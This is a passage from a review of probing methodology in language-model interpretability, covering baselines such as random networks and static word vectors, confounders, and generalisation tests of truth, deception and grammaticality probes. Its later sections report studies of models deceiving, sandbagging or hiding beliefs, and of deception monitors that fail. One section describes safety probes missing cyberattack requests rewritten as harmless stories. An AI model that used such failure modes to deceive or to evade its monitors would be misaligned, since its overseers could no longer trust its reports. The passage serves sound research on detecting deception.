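Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but they are much worse at memorising words. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer must depend more on something the network learned. This evidence is indirect, because a low control score shows that word identity is less accessible but not what the probe used instead. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt therefore wrote that comparing ELMo's two layers only reopens the question of which represents parts of speech better.

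Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that the control task bears little resemblance to language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. They preferred to compare the activations with a simplified version of the same activations. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent.

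The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which extracts labels by prompting the model, scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a control score depends both on the probe and on how easily the probe can recover word identity from the representation.

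Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. One approach is to ask what a probe could memorise and randomise the labels at that level. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by 0.28 AUROC on average for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

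### What the words alone can predict

To support a claim that a network computed a property, a probe should beat a classifier that has no access to the network's computation. The simplest such classifier uses the input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. A text-only classifier can instead use word counts, or word vectors from a separate, much simpler model.

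This comparison matters for one of the best-known probing results. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models. They then used ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty) to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. On held-out places, R² was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. For the death years of historical figures, it was between 0.79 and 0.84. They concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model" and learn more than superficial statistics.

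The two researchers also noted that a model might store only which country a place is in. The probe could then give each country's direction a weight equal to the country's average latitude, producing a respectable map that exists only in the probe. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put missing countries in the right direction but not in the right spot, which the researchers call weak evidence for a learned map.

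Gurnee and Tegmark probed from the first layer onwards, so their results do not show how much of this information was already in the words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors. These give each word a single vector based on which other words it tends to appear with, and Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. On the same places and split, R² was 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the set of vectors. For death years it was 0.42 to 0.57.

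The words that appear near a place name contain geographical information because places near each other share languages, institutions and weather. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this information gets into word vectors. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of a normalised table of how often words occur together. If those frequencies depend on an underlying continuous variable, such as position on a map, a linear function can recover the variable from the word vectors.

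Llama-2 still beats the static word vectors by a wide margin, but Barenholtz found that its advantage was mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within countries and centuries, every representation ordered the items poorly. Part of the gap also came from identifying which entity a name refers to. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles matched a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 on death years. Llama-2 may still have a map, but an R² of 0.9 for coordinates is weak evidence of one, since a method that does no computation over the name reaches more than half that score.

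The same problem affects claims about inner states. In stories whose writer had been told never to name the character's emotion or use a direct synonym, static vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Banning the obvious keywords therefore still leaves information about the emotion in the other words. Static vectors also separated sentences about pain from matched controls about equally well. Barenholtz notes that this baseline does not apply to experiments in which researchers change the activations and watch behaviour.

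For the embedding baseline, averaging the embeddings over the whole name is a fairer test than using only the last token's embedding. Pythia splits most of these names into several tokens, typically three, so the last token's embedding may represent only the end of a name, and a probe on almost any later layer will beat it.

### A dead salmon and a random network

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. For each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume), they tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce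 about eight false positives on average in that many tests. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons left no significant voxels, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

The point was that many researchers skipped the correction. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues surveyed 2008 papers in five journals and found that between 25% and 40% of comparable brain-imaging studies had not used a correction.

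*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. For a probe, the obvious test case is a network with the same architecture and random weights. The analogy is imperfect because a random network does process its input. In the original fMRI study, no information about the photographs reached the salmon's brain, so every significant voxel was noise and a stricter threshold removed it. A probe on a random network can recover real information about the text, and correcting for multiple comparisons will not remove the resulting score.

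The paper therefore proposes a test against the random networks themselves. Build B copies of the network with fresh random weights, fit and score a probe on each in the same way as on the trained network, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network, which under the null hypothesis is one more draw from the same distribution. Including it keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any B. The smallest possible p-value falls as B grows, from about 0.048 with 20 random networks to 0.0099 with 100.

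Testing every layer calls for a further correction. The standard version of BERT, the language model used in two of the paper's experiments, has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.0042, which is unattainable with 100 random networks. Comparing the best trained layer with the best layer of each random network avoids the problem.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 randomly reinitialised networks and ten-fold cross-validation. In the first, probes used BERT activations, averaged over each sentence, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. None was distinguishable from the reinitialised networks, although the later layers showed a growing advantage.

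This result is not strong evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Each probe was trained on about 900 sentences, each represented in 768 dimensions. With so few examples per dimension, a probe may miss much of what a trained network contains, which makes a real difference hard to detect.

For parts of speech, the researchers fitted logistic probes to individual tokens from 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier work had found, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. Even those layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag.

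The third experiment again used Gurnee and Tegmark's place names, with Pythia-160m, a small language model, and activations averaged over each name. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through the random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. With trained layers, the final R² was somewhat higher than with random ones.

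That last difference was about 25 standard deviations, measured by the spread among random networks. These all score nearly the same, so even a small gain can be highly significant. The baseline also gets easier to beat with depth, because random layers slowly degrade the information. A trained last layer could beat 0.38 just by preserving what was in the embeddings. To show that the layers had improved on their input, we would also have to compare their scores with the 0.45.

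### Why random networks preserve their input

A random square matrix nearly always has an inverse, so multiplying a vector by one almost never destroys information. Random layers also tend to keep different inputs apart and similar ones close together. In a language model, the embedding also remains part of the running sum that makes up every later activation. A probe on a random network can therefore still detect words such as "awful" and "superb", which are enough to classify many film reviews as positive or negative.

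Failing to beat a random network does not show that the trained network lacks the information, only that the probe provides no evidence that training added any. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely recover from the token embeddings. Training can still change the representation in a way that accuracy does not reflect, as it did in ELMo's second layer, which had almost the same accuracy as an untrained network but a much lower control score.

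Which parts to randomise depends on the claim. Randomising everything tests whether training as a whole helped. Keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers helped, and resetting a single block tests whether that block helped. The paper also suggests partly trained checkpoints, for claims about when a property emerges, and random rotations of the activations. Rotations are useless for most linear probes. If every activation is rotated in the same way, the probe can rotate its weights to match. This doesn't change the weights' length, so the score stays exactly the same even with an L2 penalty. Rotations are informative only for methods that treat individual neurons as special.

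### Test sets that a lookup table can solve

The near-ties between trained and untrained networks may partly reflect the test sets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 data sets for edge probing, in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases. Many test items also appeared in the training data, so a lookup table could label them without using any activations. By their count, memorisation could solve 97% of one part-of-speech test set and 87% of one for names of people, places and organisations, but only 3% of one for relations between nouns. (They describe these as items with a single label in training. The 97% looks too high for that, since many common English words have several tags, and may include any word already seen with the same tag.)

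They removed the memorisable items and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. On the 97% data set, with a small neural network as the probe, BERT scored 84% and the random copy scored 49%. The reported drops imply that they scored about 97% and 83% before the filtering, so filtering widened the gap from about 14 points to 35. In 11 of the 17 data sets, the random copy's score fell more than BERT's.

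The filter removes the items for which recognising the word is enough, so the random network's score was bound to fall. BERT's 84% is more informative. Filtering did not always separate the two networks, though. On one test of whether two words are grammatically linked, linear probes on the filtered data scored 64% with BERT and 63% with the random network.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed an earlier response to the near-ties, called description-length probing. It measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, and includes the probe's complexity in the total. Untrained networks needed longer codes than trained ones even when their accuracy was about the same. Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that the method is necessary for large data sets, since ordinary accuracy separates the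 networks once the memorisable items are removed.

### Four failure modes and five objections

Random baselines deal with only some of the ways in which an interpretation can fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four:

- Estimation error is variation due to the sample, the random seed or the settings, and includes uncorrected multiple tests. The original salmon is an example.
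- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for a property that the network stores in a nonlinear form.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher measures whether a property is linearly decodable and reports that the network computes it.

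Ordinary statistical practice addresses estimation error, and baselines such as random networks address much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a small system in which an input X is copied to two components, A and B, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If we explain the output by keeping some components and switching off the rest, A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce it perfectly. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, but forcing A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output, which rules out the explanation based on B alone because it predicts no change.

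For probes, non-identifiability is mainly a problem for claims about the weights, since many weight vectors can separate the same examples. In the paper's own three experiments, mismatch is the more serious danger. The scores accurately measured decodability, but it would have been a mistake to attribute them to training.

In reply to those who expect better methods to solve the problem, the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Researchers who hold that a network implements one true algorithm, and that the task is to find it, still need evidence that singles it out. A preference for simple explanations helps, but it can't decide between A alone and B alone, which are equally simple. Describing a network's behaviour statistically, without causal claims, is legitimate, but many claims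 in the field are about what a component does and so require interventions.

The last objection is that an explanation only has to be useful. This objection has some merit for probes, because a probe that works as an alarm is valuable whether or not training created the signal it detects. But a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. If a probe on a random network detects the problem equally well, a simple text classifier might do the job without access to the model's activations. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

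### Sparse autoencoders against stronger baselines

A useful method still has to beat the best available alternative, as a study of sparse autoencoders shows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. Researchers hoped these features would correspond to human concepts. If they did, a probe fitted to a handful of them should need less data and generalise better.

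In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse-autoencoder probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Their baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with only the baselines as candidates and once with sparse-autoencoder probes added. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach, by analogy with testing whether a new arrow improves an archer's existing set. Choosing by validation score also prevents the new method from winning merely because someone picked its best version on the test data.

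With plenty of balanced data, the new probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The new probes didn't meaningfully improve scores when data was scarce or unbalanced either. When some of the training labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, plain logistic regression did better than they did in a direct comparison.

The team then looked into why Bricken and colleagues had reported a small advantage for such probes in 2024. That earlier work used one data set and combined information from all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their data sets, the new probes beat baselines that read only the last token 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when both used only the last token. But most of this advantage came from the extra tokens. The win rate fell to 8.7% once the baselines included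 a probe that learns which tokens to weight.

Sparse features also seemed better at revealing problems in the data. One appeared to pick out mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar data set, and another showed that a test for AI-written text was partly testing whether the text ended with a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression revealed both problems too, although the first feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. They regard their study as one data point about sparse autoencoders, and argue that researchers should put as much effort into improving a baseline as into the method they hope will beat it.

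### The missing untrained brain

Shuffling which scans were paired with which symptoms was a decisive test of the Dutch team's canonical correlation analysis (CCA). A probe usually beats shuffled labels easily, because activations contain so much information about the input that a probe with enough data will nearly always find some relation to the label. It is harder to determine where that relation comes from.

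Brain researchers have no equivalent of an untrained network to use as a baseline. They cannot give a volunteer random connections, keep everything else about the person the same, and see how much of the correlation with behaviour remains. The nearest substitute is to predict behaviour from simpler variables such as age, which is like comparing a probe with a text-only classifier. This can expose a confounder that someone has thought to measure, whereas an untrained network preserves many properties of the input, including ones nobody has identified.

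## Testing a probe on data built in a different way

If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training has made the label easier to predict from the activations. But training can also make confounders easier to detect, and a randomly held-out test set has the same confounders as the data it was drawn from.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates the problem with a small game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Suppose a researcher fits a "truth probe" using only conversations with allies. The true bit is then always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would have identical labels, and therefore identical weights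 and held-out scores, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to exactly 1. Jayabahu fitted two probes to a Llama model's conversations with allies, using different wordings of the system prompt. Both were right on every held-out ally conversation. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other had 0.080.

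A little geometry explains how a probe can do so well on one set and so badly on the other. Suppose that the average activations of the two classes differ by t + c, where t comes from the target property and c, at right angles to it, comes from a confounder. A difference-of-averages probe has the weights w = t + c. The gap between the two classes' average scores is then

- ‖t‖² + ‖c‖² on held-out data from the same source,
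- ‖t‖² on data in which the confounder is unrelated to the label,
- ‖t‖² − ‖c‖² on data in which the confounder is reversed.

The confounder widens the gap between the classes on held-out data, so a probe that uses it can look better than one that doesn't. If c is longer than t, reversing the confounder makes the probe rank the classes the wrong way round, and its AUROC falls below 0.5.

Most confounders match the label in only some examples. If a confounder matches it in 95% of examples, a probe that detects only the confounder is 95% accurate on held-out data. In a test set of 200, only ten examples distinguish this probe from one that detects the target property. Scoring those ten separately is an easy first check, but ten is a small sample, and the check is possible only if the researcher has thought of the confounder.

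### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these classifiers failed on negated statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifiers misclassified even the negations of statements from their own training data.

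Negation separates truth from the association between names, which usually go together. "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" is true, and the two names often occur near each other. Adding "not" makes the statement false but doesn't change how closely the names are associated. A probe that detects the association will therefore be right about the original statement and wrong about the negated one.

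The usual fix is to fit the probe on both affirmative and negated statements, as Bürger and colleagues did in *Truth is Universal* (2024). Negated statements are also a good test of whether a probe detects how likely a sentence is. In a comment on a 2024 blog post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, one of the two researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* reported that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama-2-70B gave it was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. Truth probes often worked on these statements anyway, so they can't have been detecting likelihood alone. The fix may have a small drawback, since adding negated statements to the training data usually made probes in a 13-billion-parameter model slightly worse on affirmative statements about other topics.

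The post reported on about 1,400 probes, fitted with eight methods on 18 data sets at ten layers of a Llama-2 model. Each probe was scored on every data set. At the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe fitted to the target data. That criterion is lenient for hard data sets. If the best probe on a two-choice task is right 62.5% of the time, random guessing reaches 80% of its accuracy. The post does not list the best accuracies, so it is hard to tell how often this matters.

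### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so researchers who want to monitor models have turned from probing for truth to probing for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) placed the same true fact after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They fitted a logistic probe to tell the two conditions apart, ignoring the last five tokens so that the remaining text could still have ended in a truth or a lie. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in very different situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

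These were real out-of-distribution tests, and the probe did well on them. But using the probe as an alarm also requires a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. The original work reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the code that set the threshold, and corrected the figure to 73.2%.

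Results on smaller models and other data sets were much worse. Natarajan and colleagues fitted probes of the same design to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten deception data sets. The AUROC averaged 0.689 and was 0.374 on one data set in which models are pressured to contradict facts they know. When the team instead fitted a separate probe to each data set and tested it on a held-out fifth of the same data, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was solved.

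The team also fitted 2,000 variants of the probe. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the variants' scores, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. Picking the best wording for each type of deception raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but that figure is an upper limit because the team picked the wordings by their test scores.

New data also have to differ in the right way. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted similar probes to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In-distribution, three of their five probes had an AUROC of 1.000. On a set of 54 examples called AI Liar, the best score was 0.992, while on a set called Roleplaying it was only 0.706. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same reply and differ only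 in the system prompt. In Roleplaying, the prompt is the same and the replies differ. AI Liar was new material, but it kept the construction of the training data and probably some of its confounders. (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter model, so size may matter too.)

A detector can score well on mixed data while failing on one type of example. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models. Only 9% and 4% of the deceptive test responses were spontaneous, and the rest came from models that had been told to deceive. On the spontaneous responses, the detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.72. When all deceptive responses are compared with the same truthful ones, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each type. A detector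 that was perfect on instructed lies and at chance on spontaneous ones would therefore score 0.95 and 0.98 overall, almost exactly what the paper reports.

Cooney and colleagues tested a still harder case, in which the tendency to lie comes from training. Three of their four detectors use activations or output probabilities. These three had median balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) between 0.81 and 0.85 on models prompted to lie. These medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on 13 models that the team had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender.

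Such a drop is only informative if the new labels are right. A model trained to say that the sky is green might now represent it as green, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex, and in neither case would it be lying. Cooney and colleagues studied seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models believed something other than what they said. This casts doubt on earlier detection results, both good and bad. For their own models, they checked that the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning and affected other tasks. This check favours detectors that read the reasoning. One such detector scored 0.82, which the team attributes partly to how it chose the models.

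### True and false answers under the same prompt

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods that models produce while playing a role, to find out what lie detectors respond to. The team wrote prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in the role and once as the ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. The team kept only questions on which the assistant was right and the persona clearly wrong, and the first author checked all of them by hand.

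They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if it suits the role. The reason for this broader definition is that a false answer can mislead a user whatever role the model is playing. Natarajan and colleagues, by contrast, list the flagging of fiction and role-play among the faults of earlier probes. Knowing whether a probe follows the assistant's beliefs or the persona's is useful under either definition.

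When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the prompt alone revealed the label, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. The team therefore placed both answers to each question after the persona prompt and scored the probes again.

The score of the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads the model's activations after the model is asked "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of a third probe, by Cundy and Gleave, hardly changed (0.906 and 0.901). Its training data pair a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, so the probe could not learn to rely on the prompt to tell them apart.

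The model had not written the true answers in that context, and pasted text could confuse a probe. To check this, the team pasted both answers under the assistant prompt instead. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991 and the instruction probe 0.819, so pasting alone does not explain the failures.

Under a persona prompt, the true answer is the less likely one, and it disobeys the instruction to play the role. Von Klinski's team built three further data sets to separate such properties from truth:

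- For likelihood, the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most earlier answers are wrong. The wrong answer to the next question is then more likely than the right one, which the team confirmed for every pair.
- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves open whether the reply should agree with her.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

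In each set, a probe that detects only truth should have an AUROC of 1, and one that detects only the rival property should have an AUROC of 0. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, including those for a new probe by the same team.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
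| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" questions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance test was the most damaging. On Llama, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.5 on it, and the remaining probe ranked answers the wrong way round with the original prompts and on the persona-belief test.

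The three tests only partly explain the failures under the persona prompt. Cundy and Gleave's probe had the lowest compliance score but did not fail under that prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests, scoring at least 0.990 on each, but scored 0.171 under the persona prompt. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character may work quite differently inside a model. The researchers conclude that other confounders probably remain.

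The new probe is also linear and differs mainly in its training data. Besides simple true and false statements and their negations, the data include questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No". The instructed answer is always wrong, so obeying means answering falsely. Adding these questions raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score under the persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976. Most of the improvement over the original truth probe's score of 0.607 under the persona prompt had already come from a separate change, reading the activation at the end of the model's turn rather than at the last word.

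The team says that the perfect scores on the confounder tests "should not come as a big surprise", because it designed the training data to separate those properties from truth. The persona result is more impressive, but in that test, as in the training data, the true answer goes against an instruction. The new probe also scored below its average on some personas. On Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers add that they tested only single-turn conversations, with personas set by a prompt, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They also say that the probe might fail because of confounders they did not consider.

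### Missing information or a wrong direction

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may lack the information, or the probe's weights may point in the wrong direction. Fitting a second probe to the new data helps distinguish the two. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe on the Roleplaying data set, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested it on three other data sets. They then fitted probes directly to those three sets and scored them by cross-validation.

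| Test data | Probe fitted on Roleplaying | Probe fitted on the test data's own source |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming a lie when asked | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, written report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second column of scores comes from probes restricted to the first 100 principal components of the Roleplaying activations. Even that small subspace held enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in every data set, so the transferred probe did poorly because of the direction it had learned.

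But a probe fitted to the sandbagging data can exploit confounders in that data. Its score of 0.869 shows that something in the activations predicts the label there, but that something may not be deception. Another of Yoo and Skapars' experiments gives better evidence of a shared signal. They searched for small sets of components, between 8 and 15 on average, on which a probe with weights fitted only to Roleplaying would do well on other datasets. These probes scored about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the target data, so these scores are again upper limits for a probe that has to work on unseen kinds of deception.

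To avoid using those labels, they had a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the difference between them would hold in other situations. Using the 19 components it rated highest raised the score on the reports from 0.706 to 0.881, but the score on sandbagging rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. All of these results come from one model and one source data set.

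Jayabahu found an even larger contrast in a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals. A probe fitted on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, while one fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have picked up a copy of the bit from the prompt. But the first probe's score already implied that the bit could be decoded, because reversing the sign of its weights turns 0.006 into 0.994. The low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

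### Long prompts and Gemini

A probe can also fail because of how it combines many tokens into one score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe applies the same weights to every token's activation and averages the results. It missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long prompts, where the request is surrounded by software code and the prompt can be nearly a million tokens long.

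The probe failed because its score was an average over the whole prompt. If 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt describe an attack, they contribute about 0.1% of the score. Using the highest moving average instead reduced the share of missed long attacks to 1.73%, even though the probe was still linear. But it also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

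The probe the team chose for further work learns which tokens to weight, averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. A different probe trained on long prompts gave similar results but took 22 times the resources to train.

The fix for long prompts did not work for all other changes in the data. The simple probe missed 47.56% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, and the chosen probe missed 42.46%. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, and the team recommends passing uncertain cases to a language model to check.

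### Essays from nine collections

Probes for properties other than deception also fail on new data. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, fitted probes to predict how well language learners write. They used 6,049 texts by beginner to advanced learners, drawn from nine collections in seven languages, and turned the texts into vectors with seven different models. They measured agreement with human ratings using the quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

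The probes averaged 0.587 with a random split and 0.379 when the researchers held out one whole collection at a time for testing. A baseline that used only text, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

The collections differ in language, topic, type of task, method of rating and mix of levels. In the Italian collection, 775 of 806 texts are at two neighbouring levels, while most texts in one of the English collections are at higher levels. A probe that only identified the collection and predicted its average level, rounded to a whole level, would have a kappa of about 0.23 on the full data. It could not do this on a left-out collection, because it would not have learned that collection's average.

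Part of the drop occurs because kappa tends to be lower within a single collection, where the levels vary less. This may also be why the baseline fell. The remaining 0.379 is still well above zero, so there could be some general signal of proficiency, but most of what transfers may be just text length.

### Grammar across phenomena and languages

Grammaticality probes have passed tests that deception probes failed. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the plain difference of averages as their probe, fitted it on one type of error, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, and tested it on others. They counted a transfer as successful if the probe was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points.

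At the last token of the sentence, the share of data set pairs on which the probes succeeded ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out pairs in which both data sets covered the same grammatical phenomenon lowered this share by only about two percentage points on average. At the token just before the error, where the two versions of a sentence do not yet differ in grammaticality, the probes detected no difference.

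Li and Kim then tested whether other properties could explain the result. Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so Li and Kim refitted the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that depended on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, but average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model. Probes fitted on plausible sentences were about one percentage point less accurate on implausible ones. They also calculated directions for truth, plausibility and similar properties, and subtracted the part of the grammar probe that lay along them. This made little difference to accuracy, whereas subtracting the average direction of other grammar probes reduced it to about chance.

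Transfer between languages was less consistent. In the two Llama models tested on other languages, probes fitted on English did nearly as well as probes fitted on the target language, but in two of the other three models they did much worse. This fits the earlier finding by Wang, Qiu and colleagues that a probe fitted on damaged English sentences worked better in Swedish than in Russian.

The successful probes were only modestly accurate, at about 67% on English sentences in the five strongest models. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.73, not much higher than the 0.689 that Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes averaged on new data. The grammar result counts as a success and the deception result as a failure largely because the studies made different claims. Li and Kim wanted to know whether different grammatical errors have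 something in common in the activations, and a small but consistent effect is enough to show that they do. A deception alarm with the same AUROC would be of little use. The grammar study also has stronger evidence that the effect comes from the target property, because it tested the obvious alternative explanations one by one.

### Designing the test

The first step is to list the other properties the probe might be detecting, and the best way to find them is to look at how the data was made. The list should include anything that differs systematically between positive and negative examples, such as the system prompt, topic, length or author of the text. For probes of truth or deception, it should also include likelihood, obedience to instructions and agreement with the user or persona.

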